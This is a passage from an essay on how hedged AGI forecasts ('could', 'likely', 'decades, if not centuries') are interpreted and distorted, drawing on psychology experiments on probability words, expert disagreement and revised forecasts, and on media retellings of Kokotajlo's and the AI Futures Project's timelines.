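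Two people seem to disagree when one gives a minimum and the other a maximum, even if their estimates are compatible. One expert might say that AGI is at least five years away and another that it is less than fifteen years away, when both expect it in ten. A journalist looking for two sides could easily present their statements as a disagreement.

McKinsey's "decades away, at the very least" uses a much coarser unit. The next unit up is centuries, so by the same reasoning readers would expect a wait of twenty to a hundred years, probably nearer to twenty. Teigen reports that when a forecast gives a range, people count any outcome inside it as correctly predicted and are much harsher on one just outside. If they treat a single limit of twenty years the same way, they would judge McKinsey right if AGI arrived in 2045 but wrong if it arrived in 2042, though a company would need much the same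 plans for either.

The emphasis in "at the very least" might even weaken the claim. Teigen found that people consider "Jack has two cars" more believable than "it is certain that Jack has two cars", perhaps because mentioning certainty suggests that somebody has doubted the claim.

"Can" and "could" usually refer to the extreme of a range. Teigen describes experiments in which people saw how long a sample of computer batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and completed sentences about them. They wrote that a battery "will" last 1.5 hours and "can" last 3.5 hours, although as few as 5–10% of the batteries lasted that long. Teigen got a similar result when he asked students to complete "it is possible to win…" about a lottery with ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. Most wrote $1,000, and they gave the same answer when he then asked what it was "almost impossible" to win.

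In statements about AGI, "could" can refer to either an early or a late extreme, depending on the verb that follows. "AGI could arrive in two years" gives the earliest plausible date, and "AGI could take fifty years" gives a very late one. But people who translate "could" into a probability on its own give a much higher number than these uses suggest. In Wark's survey, the most common answer was 50%. A speaker may use "could" for a 10% chance while some readers take it to mean 50%.

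"Likely" is also misleading because people use it for whatever is typical. In an experiment on the cost of a highway, 79% of participants called a cost of $100–110 million, in the middle of the distribution, "likely", although a chart showed them that it had only a 16% chance. Few people called costs at either end likely when those also had a 16% chance. A reader who sees that 2028 is Kokotajlo's "most likely" year for AGI may well conclude that AGI is likely in 2028.

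### "If not", "many" and "most"

"Decades, if not centuries" is ambiguous because "if not" can mean "perhaps even", as in "hundreds, if not thousands, of people came", or "though not", as in "a competent, if not brilliant, pianist". On the first reading, AGI will take decades and may take centuries. On the second, it will take decades but should arrive within about a hundred years. Most readers probably choose the first, since someone who didn't expect centuries would have little reason to mention them. Readers can't hear the tone of voice that usually makes the meaning clear in speech.

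The meaning of LeCun's "years, if not decades" would change even more. If he meant "though not decades", he was forecasting AGI by the mid-2030s or so, which would put him much closer to the company leaders he is usually quoted against. But he also said that AGI was "not around the corner", so he more likely meant "perhaps even decades".

"Perhaps even centuries" still doesn't specify how likely a wait of centuries is. Kent lists "perhaps" as a synonym for "possible", which he uses for events without odds. The battery experiments suggest that a writer might add "if not centuries" for an outcome with a 5–10% chance. In Wark's survey, the most common answer for "possibly" was 50%, which suggests that some readers would think a wait of centuries was as likely as not. Those studies tested "can" and "possibly", so how much readers would misunderstand "if not" is a guess.

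"Many" is less clear than most probability words. In Wark's survey, 40% of respondents refused to give a number for it, and the most common answer among the rest was "10 to 1,000". On that reading, "many" of the AI researchers contacted for the 2023 survey could mean anything from 0.05% to about 5% of them. "Believe" is also unclear. Analysts most often took it to mean a 70% chance, but only 55% of them gave a figure within 10 points of that.

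"Most" means more than half, so a survey can disprove a claim about what most researchers think. Careful readers might take "many researchers" to mean a minority because, by Grice's principle, a writer who knew that most researchers held the view would say so. Someone reading quickly could just as easily take it to mean researchers in general, especially if the writer doesn't mention the others.

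"Many" can accurately describe opposing views in the same survey. In the 2023 survey, about 120 respondents, a seventh of those asked, gave high-level machine intelligence a chance of 4% or less within 20 years, and about as many gave it 75% or more. It is therefore true that "many researchers think human-level AI is very unlikely by 2043" and also that "many researchers think it will probably exist by 2043". Both statements would be false if "most" replaced "many".

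Respondents to Wark's survey were more willing to define vague dates than vague numbers of people. Only 7% refused to define "the next few years", though the rest were split between three, four and five years. Readers of a report written in December 2026 could take AGI "in the next few years" to mean by the end of 2029, 2030 or 2031, a narrower spread than many forecasters' own ranges.

### Words, numbers and false precision

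The best argument for verbal hedges is that a number can make a forecaster seem to know more than they do. A forecast of "37% by 2035" sounds like the result of a calculation, but there are no past cases of AGI to base one on. Budescu cites this worry about false precision as a reason most people avoid exact numbers.

A single probability also leaves out how good the evidence is. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, separate uncertainty about a fact from doubts about the science behind it. They give the example of a coin that somebody has flipped and covered. The chance of heads is one half, but someone who suspects the coin's owner of trickery should be much less confident in that figure. Readers can't tell from "a 50% chance of AGI by 2040" how good the evidence behind it is, while "our very tentative guess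 is around 2040" gives them some idea.

Words can also give clearer advice than numbers. In one study that Teigen describes, people rated an investment forecast as clearer when it said "unlikely" than when it gave a 25% chance. Kent's opponents, whom he called "poets", also rightly argued that many readers are poets too, and will miss the precise meaning however carefully the writer words it. Kent deplored this but admitted it was true.

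Teigen reports that speakers prefer to express probabilities in words but listeners prefer to receive numbers, although the listeners' preference weakens when nobody knows the probability precisely. This helps explain why so many forecasters hedge in words, but it is weaker evidence that their readers want them to.

Exact numbers can suggest false precision, which a forecaster can avoid by giving a range. Budescu and colleagues suggest writing "likely (66%–85%)" about one event and "likely (80%–90%)" about another on which scientists agree more closely. In their study, people who saw a narrow range beside "very likely" thought the authors meant a range about 11 points wide, compared with 23 points for those who saw the IPCC's wider range. Wintle and colleagues report that when a Canadian intelligence unit began adding numbers to its phrases in 2004, as in "very unlikely (1/10)", analysts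 resisted at first but grew used to it.

Readers also misunderstand ranges. Teigen reports that they often treat every value inside a range as equally likely, and that less numerate people tend to think a narrow range is more likely to be right than a wide one, when the opposite is true. A reader of Ord's range of 3 to 100 years might think AGI is as likely in 2120 as in 2035, or conclude that Ord has no idea. His median of 2038 prevents the first mistake, so a writer with room for only one more number should include the median.

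### One forecast in three sentences

The imaginary forecaster in the earlier example gave a 10% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2028. All three sentences in the table are consistent with that forecast if "unlikely" means below 33%, as the IPCC defines it. The predictions come from research on other subjects.

| Sentence | Probability readers would give | What they would think about |
|---|---|---|
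| "AGI is unlikely by the end of 2028." | About 30% on average, with a wide spread | Why it won't arrive, and perhaps whether experts disagree |
| "AGI could arrive by the end of 2028." | Often about 50%, with little agreement | Why it might arrive |
| "There is a small chance (5–20%) that AGI will arrive by the end of 2028." | Usually 5–20% | Mainly why it might arrive, but also why the chance is small |

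The first sentence sounds the most sceptical, but the average reader would still think AGI about three times as likely as the forecaster does. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, best estimates for "unlikely" averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 21 points, so some readers would put the chance well above 40%. But they would probably do little about it, like the participants who advised Marianne against a treatment that was "quite uncertain" to help.

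"Could" would probably encourage action, because it resembles "some possibility", which persuaded nearly everyone to recommend the treatment. A writer who wants readers to prepare for an early AGI therefore has a reason to choose "could", and one who wants to calm them has a reason to choose "unlikely", even when the forecast is the same.

The third sentence should convey the probability most accurately, though not to every reader. When the official range appeared beside the phrase, 82% of best estimates fell inside it. The sentence also doesn't cover the years after 2028, so someone who understood it perfectly could expect AGI in 2030 or in 2100. Adding the forecaster's median, with the words "and an even chance by the end of 2036", would give readers information about those later years.

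## Experiments on expert conflict, revised forecasts and near or distant dates

Most articles about AGI contain more than one forecast. They typically give conflicting dates from different experts or report that someone has changed their mind. Psychologists have tested how people react to both situations, again mostly with climate forecasts, and two political scientists have tested reactions to near and distant AI dates.

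### Two dates or one wide range

Suppose one expert expects AGI in 2030 and another expects it in 2060. They conflict, so at least one of them is wrong. If both instead say "some time between 2030 and 2060", the earliest and latest dates are the same, but the experts agree on an imprecise forecast and may both be right.

In *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, Benjamin and Budescu (2018) tested how people respond to this difference. They showed 130 New York students pairs of expert forecasts of sea level rise at southern California's ports over 50 years. Each student saw a conflicting pair, an imprecise pair and a hybrid pair, in which the experts' ranges met only at the midpoint. After each pair, the students gave a best guess and a range of likely values, and bet $10 on the guess. In a second study, 937 adults, most from a national online panel, did much the same with 30 different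 hybrid pairs.

All the pairs ran from 10 to 40 inches, so adding 2,020 turns them into AGI dates.

| The two experts' forecasts | The same pair as AGI dates | Average width of students' range | Average width of online participants' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise: both 10–40 inches | Both 2030–2060 | 23.3 inches | 17.8 inches |
| Conflicting: 10 inches and 40 inches | 2030 and 2060 | 21.7 inches | 17.0 inches |
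| Hybrid: 10–25 and 25–40 inches (varied online) | 2030–2045 and 2045–2060 | 20.1 inches | 15.8 inches |

The students' best guesses averaged about 25 inches for every pair. Their ranges were narrower than the experts' 30-inch range, especially for the hybrid pair, where the median range was about a third narrower. For that pair, the average student's range was 14.3 to 34.8 inches, or 2034 to 2055 on the AGI scale. A reader who narrowed AGI forecasts in the same way would drop the earliest years, which leave the least time to prepare.

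Conflict explains only part of this narrowing. The online participants' average range was 41% narrower than the experts' even when the two experts agreed completely, and the hybrid pairs narrowed it by only another two inches.

The students also rated the conflicting pair worst and the imprecise pair best on seven of eight qualities, including credibility and completeness. They were least confident in their own guesses after seeing the conflicting pair. The psychologist Michael Smithson had similarly found that people generally dislike conflict between sources more than imprecision. The preference isn't universal, though. In another study that Benjamin and Budescu describe, insurers charged more for flood cover when two risk models conflicted, but more for house-fire cover when the models agreed on a wide range.

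Participants saw two ranges as agreeing if they overlapped or if one lay inside the other. They rated ranges that only touched, or had a gap between them, much like outright conflict. This suggests that writers could make AGI forecasts look less contradictory by printing the ranges alongside the medians. Kokotajlo's and Ord's 80% intervals overlap for more than twenty years, but their medians of 2030 and 2038 look like a disagreement on their own.

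Explaining why experts differ may help less. Benjamin and Budescu told some students that both experts had used the same climate model and told others that the experts had used different models. This had no significant effect on the students' answers. Readers of AGI forecasts might also pay little attention to a note that two experts define AGI differently, although differing definitions are easier to grasp than differing climate models.

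Readers also differ in how they explain disagreement between experts. According to research that Benjamin and Budescu cite, people who know little about a subject are more likely to attribute it to incompetence, while better-informed people suspect bias and conflicts of interest. People who are good with numbers more often attribute it to the unpredictability of the events, which is probably the most useful explanation for disagreement about AGI dates.

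### One quotation from each side

An article that quotes one expert who expects AGI soon and one who doesn't looks the same whether experts are evenly split or divided 19 to one. Critics of journalism call the second case false balance, because a view held by one in 20 experts gets half of the quotations.

An article that balances two camps fairly can still mislead readers about AGI, because many experts belong to neither. Only about two sevenths of the researchers surveyed in 2023 were at either extreme on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so quoting one from each end would leave out the other five sevenths.

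Presenting experts as opponents may also reduce trust in all of them. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) reviews a study in which people read either conflicting or consistent messages about whether red meat causes cancer. Those who read conflicting messages trusted scientists less. The difference was larger when researchers or findings disagreed than when a single source changed its advice.

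Writers can avoid false balance by saying how many experts hold each view, but this can backfire when experts largely agree. In another study in the review, greater agreement among experts raised support for environmental policy among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among people who didn't, perhaps because they suspected collusion. This is unlikely to be a problem with AGI dates, because experts disagree so widely about them.

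### Readers expect a revised forecast to move again

People may forgive a source for changing its advice, but they also draw conclusions from the direction of the change. If a forecaster has just raised a probability, most people expect the forecaster to raise it again. Five experiments with invented forecasts established this pattern, which psychologists call the trend effect.

In the first experiment, 62 students in Oslo read about a climate scientist who had forecast a sea-level rise of 20 cm by 2100 and later raised this to 40 cm. On average, they expected her next forecast to be 50 cm. Students who read that she had lowered her forecast from 60 cm to 40 cm expected 37 cm. The pattern was the same for the probability of a 3°C rise in temperature. When her latest figure was 70%, students expected 75% next if she had raised it from 60%, and 62% if she had lowered it from 80%. Only 16% expected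 her to repeat her latest forecast.

People may expect a trend in forecasts to continue because they think human experts revise their views too cautiously and still have some way to go. The second experiment tested this by telling half of its 243 American participants that a computer model had made the forecasts. The effect hardly changed, with 68% expecting the computer's trend to continue and 73% expecting the human's to.

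In the third experiment, about Norwegian grain harvests, participants were more likely to expect another revision in the same direction when the news was bad. When the expert had lowered her forecast, 77% expected her to lower it again, but only 52% expected another increase when she had raised it. This was probably partly because many participants already expected climate change to do harm.

The last two experiments looked at worry as well as expectations. In one, students compared three mountains that all had a yellow (moderate) landslide warning. Most (61%) thought people living below the mountain whose warning had risen from green would be the most worried, while 28% chose the mountain whose warning had fallen from red. In the other, people read about the risk of an earthquake in one or more cities. They again expected trends to continue, but those who read about only one city were about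 equally concerned whether its risk had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The trend seems to affect people's expectations of the next forecast more than their concern about the risk.

Hohle and Teigen (2018), in *When probabilities change*, ran four more studies to test when the effect holds. It persisted when people thought about the reasons for a revision, and even when two different experts had made the two forecasts. It disappeared when people saw an earlier forecast that went against the trend, as in the sequence 70%, 60%, 70%.

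When the sea-level forecast changed, the Oslo students expected the next one to move further in the same direction, by between about a sixth and a half of the change. If these results carry over to AGI, readers who learn that the survey date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 would expect the next survey to give a date between 2040 and 2045.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast to later dates in December 2025, then to earlier ones in August and November 2026. Someone who read only the December post would probably have expected more delays, while someone who first heard of the project in November would probably expect even earlier dates. A reader who knew about all three revisions would see no consistent trend. A writer can therefore weaken the trend effect by including one more past forecast.

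Extending a trend can mislead badly. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, the repeat respondents' date moved from 2062 to 2076. Extending that move would have suggested a date in the 2080s or so for the next survey, but the date in the 2022 survey was 2060.

Revising a forecast can also affect how people judge the forecaster. Hohle and Teigen found that if an event happened, people considered a forecaster who had gone from 50% down to 40% less accurate than one who had only ever said 40%, even though the first had once been closer to the truth. Similarly, if AGI arrives by 2030, experts who had lowered their probability of that may get less credit than experts who never published the higher figure, which gives them a reason not to publish revisions.

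### When a predictable drift is rational

The researchers who first described the trend effect considered it an error. They argued that an expert who expected to raise her forecast next year should already have raised it, so her latest figure is the best guess of her next one. Yudkowsky has similarly complained about forecasters whose views drift slowly in a predictable direction.

Lewis, in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that this goes too far. A rational forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

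P(now) = E[P(later)]

This rule fixes the average change in a forecast, but the forecast can still be more likely to fall than to rise, because a large chance of a small fall can cancel out a small chance of a large rise.

The probability that something will happen by a fixed date usually falls as time passes without it happening. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it, and that nothing else they learn will change this figure. The chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030 is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The table shows how this forecast changes as years pass without AGI.

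| Date | Years left | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030, if it hasn't arrived yet |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 4 | 34% |
| End of 2027 | 3 | 27% |
| End of 2028 | 2 | 19% |
| End of 2029 | 1 | 10% |
| End of 2030 | 0 | 0% |

In 2027 there is a 90% chance that the forecast falls to 27.1% and a 10% chance that AGI arrives and the forecast rises to 100%. The average is 0.9 × 27.1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 34.4%, the same as the starting forecast. The forecaster can therefore be 90% sure of lowering the figure next year and still be right not to lower it now. There is about a 66% chance that the forecast will fall every year until it reaches zero.

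The same forecaster's median date would move later each year that AGI didn't arrive. With a constant 10% chance each year, the median is always about 6.6 years away, and with a 3.4% chance it is always about twenty. So the old joke that AGI is permanently twenty years off could describe a consistent forecaster. But a constant yearly chance means the forecaster has learned nothing from two decades of research about how close AGI is, which is hard to defend.

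A forecast can also drift without a deadline. In Lewis's example, a forecaster might have given Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning the 2022 French presidential election. Because Macron was the favourite, the next piece of news was more likely to help than hurt him. Good news might raise the forecast to 63%, while bad news, being more of a surprise, might lower it to 54%. For the average to stay at 60%, good news must be twice as likely as bad. In general, new evidence is more likely to move a forecast away from 50% than towards it.

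Lewis's argument justifies some of the answers in the trend experiments, but not the pattern. When the climate scientist gave a 70% chance of warming, it was reasonable to expect a slightly higher figure next time. That was just as reasonable for people who had seen her come down from 80%, but they expected a lower one. Under Lewis's argument, expectations should depend on the current forecast and the shape of the uncertainty around it. The previous forecast should matter only if forecasters react too slowly to evidence, so that one revision makes only part of the necessary adjustment.

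The expert panel's time-horizon forecasts of spring 2026 suggest that AI forecasters may have been slow in this way. Readers who expected dates to keep moving earlier after 2023 were mostly right, but the AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December 2025, so the pattern was not a safe rule. Lewis points out that it takes a record across many questions to tell slow forecasters from good ones whose forecasts happen to drift.

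Lewis's argument also applies to people who gave early AGI dates and then watched other forecasters move toward them. On each of ten questions, a well-informed crowd might say 90% while one person says 99%. If nine of the events happen, the crowd will have moved toward that person nine times. Yet the person's average squared error is 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090, because the one miss adds so much error. The crowd's movement toward someone is therefore poor evidence of that person's skill unless somebody also scores the forecasts.

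### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Experts who know their forecasts will probably change may hesitate to say so for fear of looking incompetent. Whether saying so makes them look incompetent depends largely on how they express their doubt.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or past global warming. Some saw only an estimate. Others also saw a range, or a sentence saying there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Each score in the table is an average rating.

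| What people rated | Estimate alone | Estimate with a range | Estimate with a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain without significantly reducing trust in it or in the writers. The verbal warning reduced trust in both, although the effect on trust in the writers disappeared when the team repeated the experiment. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), a larger study of COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people, found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but found no effect on trust in its source. A small loss of trust in the number is sensible, because a range shows that the estimate is less exact than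 a single figure suggests.

These were figures about the past and present, which somebody could in principle check. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) tested forecasts in 12 studies with 17,615 people. In most of the studies, participants predicted the result of an upcoming match and then saw a prediction from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points in total, while others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points. Participants then either chose whether their own prediction or the adviser's would decide their bonus, or adjusted their own prediction.

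In 11 of the 12 studies, people who saw a range followed the advice more, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. It didn't matter whether people knew the adviser's track record. One of the studies asked about future deaths from COVID-19, which is a little closer to forecasting AGI than predicting a basketball score is. But a forecast of AGI may take decades to check, and its range can be far wider. Some research reviewed by Gretton and Mastroianni suggests that people rely more on narrow ranges than on wide ones, so Ord's range of 3 to 100 years might be less persuasive than one of 30 to 60 points.

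The wording of a hedge also affects how people judge the person giving it. Gaertig and Simmons's earlier paper, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, covers 11 studies with 4,806 people. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who called one outcome "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. However, people disliked it when advisers who seemed confident added "probably", according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

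Andrew Ng's "I'm not sure" about AGI in our lifetime is almost exactly the phrase that cost advisers respect. "There is a 50% chance of AGI by 2060, and I would not be surprised by any date from 2030 to 2100" admits at least as much uncertainty, but these studies suggest that people would take it better. (The dates are invented, since Ng gave none.)

Research on scientists who hedge their own results is more mixed. In one study that Gretton and Mastroianni describe, college students who read news articles about cancer research trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when the scientists themselves pointed out the limits of their work. But when researchers repeated the study with people in shopping centres, hedging improved only the journalists' credibility. In a German study of long COVID, a scientist lost trust by calling the main result "of limited significance", a hedge that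 comes close to telling readers to ignore it.

Other results conflict and are harder to explain. When people read about the side effects of an acne medicine, a range made the messenger less credible than a single figure did, but ranges did little or no harm in the studies of statistics and sports. The type of messenger seems to matter, because a fairly narrow range hurt the credibility of a drug company but not of a local clinic. AI companies might face the same problem when they publish ranges for AGI, since readers already suspect their motives, but none of these studies tested an AI company.

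Hedging a forecast may be most valuable when the forecast later changes. In a study of COVID-19 vaccines, people first read either a certain or an uncertain message about how well a vaccine worked, then learned that it worked less well than they had been told. Trust in the government's representative generally fell, but less among people who had read the uncertain message. AGI forecasters often revise their dates, so they have more reason than most to publish a range from the start.

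### Telling people 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who also led the 2019 survey of AI researchers, tested whether an early date for AI changes what people want governments to do, which is a separate question from what they think of the forecast. Their article appeared in *The Journal of Politics*, and UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives its abstract.

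Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted "transformative AI" could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The predicted date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no forecast. All participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were about losing work. They also gave their views on policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

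| Outcome | Effect of reading a forecast |
|---|---|
| Expected date of automation | Little change, perhaps somewhat sooner |
| Worry about job loss | Higher when the three groups are combined; on their own, only the 2060 group's rise was significant |
| Support for policies | No significant change |

Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried, or more supportive of any of the policies, than longer ones did. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release about the study, suggests that the 2060 forecast may have worried people because it was more believable than a claim that disruption was imminent. The press release also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which contradicts the study's abstract and the release's own account of the 2060 group.

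The safer conclusion from the 2060 result is that any effect of the date was small, not that a distant date worries people more than a near one. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a difference between two groups would have to be at least roughly 0.11 standard deviations to be significant in a simple comparison. Worry could have risen by 0.12 in the 2060 group and 0.10 in the 2026 group, and only the first increase would be significant, although the two were nearly the same.

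Menon and Zhang drew on construal-level theory, which holds that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. That would be a reason to expect 2026 to feel more real than 2060. The theory has since done badly in a much larger test, a study of 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions reported in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and Ask, 2026). Distance in time changed how abstractly people thought by only 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment. An effect that small would make it less surprising that a distant date barely changes people's politics.

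People may also accept a forecast about AI without applying it to their own jobs, as many US adults in Sacher and colleagues' survey seemed to. A forecast about "a wide range of professions" would do little to change the minds of people who think their own profession is an exception.

Participants read one short text in March 2024 and answered straight afterwards, so the study can't show what years of headlines do. Menon and Zhang did not follow them over time or test how credible they found each forecast. AI has improved a lot since then, so the same text might be more believable now. On the other hand, 2026 is nearly over without mass unemployment, and people who remember being told to expect it may trust the next early date less. The results also reveal little about executives and officials, who may have to act on a forecast rather than just give an opinion about it.

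A newer study suggests that longer exposure to the arguments can have more effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a discussion at Harvard about whether AI could threaten humanity's survival. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% rated the risk higher afterwards and none rated it lower. The few self-described experts who changed their ratings all lowered them. The audience already leaned toward taking the risk seriously. The study also measured views on danger rather than dates, so it can't show whether hearing "2030" instead of "2060" would have made a difference.

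## How hedges are lost when forecasts are retold

The participants in those experiments read forecasts in the researchers' own wording, but most people read an AGI forecast only after somebody has shortened it, often more than once. Each person who shortens it decides which hedges to keep.

### The "most bullish" superforecasters

In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published the fifth wave of its expert panel's forecasts. It included forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's test of how accurately AI systems predict events. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In its blog post, the Institute therefore called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress".

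Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the post left out the forecasters' reasons. According to the full report, many forecasters thought AI did well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sports, but struggled with geopolitics. Others pointed out that AI systems got many attempts to beat a score superforecasters had set in 2024. One respondent wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Some forecasters gave an early date because of their low opinion of the test rather than confidence in AI.

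The complaint is partly fair. The post did say that the significance of beating the benchmark "is debated", but readers couldn't tell that superforecasters were among the doubters, and "bullish" suggested the opposite. The same confusion arises with AGI, because someone may give an early date only because they have an easy threshold in mind. But Good Judgment has a stake in the matter, since it sells superforecasters' predictions, and it doesn't say how many of them had these doubts. It also quotes one superforecaster who thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI.

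The Institute doesn't appear to have answered this complaint directly. In July it announced that several AI systems had caught up, in a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. This time the title included both a probability word and the name of the test. The Institute also warned there that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time. On X, however, it wrote that several models were "now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters", without naming the test in that sentence. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* complained that most casual readers would never reach the caveats in the thread. It added that the superforecasters of 2024 had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs.

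"Statistically indistinguishable" is also a hedge that is easy to misread as "equal". It means that the data could not rule out equal accuracy, which would be true of almost any two forecasters if the test were short enough. If the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were as accurate as superforecasters, a gap as large as the one observed would still appear about 15% of the time. That is weak evidence of a gap, but it doesn't establish that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters.

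On some questions, ForecastBench gives AI systems the current price from a prediction market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten that price, after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 would pass a 5% threshold by luck. The superforecasters' median and a system from Cassi AI both came close to beating the price. A system could match superforecasters on these questions mostly by copying the market. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

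These are good reasons to doubt what the benchmark measures, but 2028 no longer looks like an especially optimistic date for beating it. In February, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on market questions. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

Retellings sometimes repeat a mistake from the source. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that experts gave rapid progress "only a 23% chance", which was how the Institute had first described the panel's answer. The article also made its own mistake by treating the panel's rapid scenario as roughly the same as superintelligence.

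### How 2034 became a date for AGI

On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2034. His median had never been 2034, and by October he was moving his dates earlier.

In January 2026, the Guardian reported 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, in a story about the model that the AI Futures Project had released at the end of December. The story also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks", while AGI only has to match the best humans. The Guardian story also gave the early 2030s as the likely date for AI that can code autonomously.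 BTW Media's *Former OpenAI researcher revises AGI timeline pushing superintelligence hopes into the 2030s* gave that as a date for AGI instead.

| Date | Text | Event | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Irish Examiner | Autonomous coding | Early 2030s |
| January 2026 | Irish Examiner | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| January 2026 | BTW Media | AGI | Early 2030s |
| January 2026 | AI Futures Project's correction | AGI (Kokotajlo's median) | December 2030 |
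| October 2026 | Voss | AGI | 2034 |

AI Futures Project's correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, explained that the model's website had displayed dates based on the settings of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland, and that the Guardian and others had presented those dates as Kokotajlo's view. The correction doesn't mention 2034, but this mix-up is probably why that year was attributed to him.

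Several news outlets also compared Kokotajlo's old most likely year for AGI with his new median. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, his most likely year was 2027 but his median was 2028, so this comparison adds a year's delay even if he hasn't changed his mind. His median moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but Voss reported a move of seven years.

Voss did mention that the revision dated from January, but only below a headline in the present tense. Kokotajlo had since changed his forecast twice. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his AGI median about a year and a half earlier, to around the middle of 2029. It also moved his median for an Automated Coder, the team's milestone for fully automating coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved that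 date earlier again, to November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Coding is an earlier milestone than AGI, so November 2027 is not directly comparable with 2034. Still, the forecasts had clearly moved earlier, while Voss's readers learned the opposite. Four weeks after the article, Lifland and colleagues published much earlier dates still.

The experiments suggest that readers expect a revised forecast to move again in the same direction. If so, the article would have led them to expect a date later than 2034.

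### What a headline has room for

Voss's eight-word headline is too short to define AGI or distinguish a median from a most likely year, but adding "in January" would have taken only two more words. A November headline on the news site Nextgov, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), kept a hedge by reporting that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Readers can't tell from "may" how likely this is, but "as soon as" shows that next year is the early end of a range.

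The Irish Examiner announced a delay to the "possible destruction of humanity" in its headline, but noted in the story that the new forecast gave no date for that. Such slips are easy to make because people can use "timeline" to refer to different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six, from the development of an AI with particular abilities to the death of every human being. Mowshowitz also worried that some people had begun "treating full superintelligence 2027 as a baseline scenario rather than a possibility".

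Forecasters are responsible for some of the confusion. A scenario has to put each event in a particular month or year, and Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put one of those years in their title, *AI 2027*. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive and that their medians were later than 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but that was on another website, so people who read only the scenario wouldn't see it.

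Journalists also can't preserve a condition that forecasters never stated clearly. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for a government slowing AI down. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed that nobody would intervene. The team decided that all its later forecasts would assume AI would develop as fast as technically possible. Its January and August dates may therefore be based on different conditions.

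### Quoting McKinsey word for word

A forecast can lose its hedges even when people quote it exactly. According to the summary line of McKinsey's 2024 explainer, "many researchers" believe AGI is "decades, if not centuries" away. Anyone who quotes only that line leaves out the qualifications in the body text and McKinsey's definition of AGI.

The line also has no date. McKinsey published it in March 2024, but a reader who finds it in a slide deck in December 2026 will naturally assume that it describes what researchers believe now. People are most likely to copy a document's summary, because it makes sense on its own, and anyone who sees only the quotation will miss a hedge in the body of the explainer.

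### How common exaggeration is in science news

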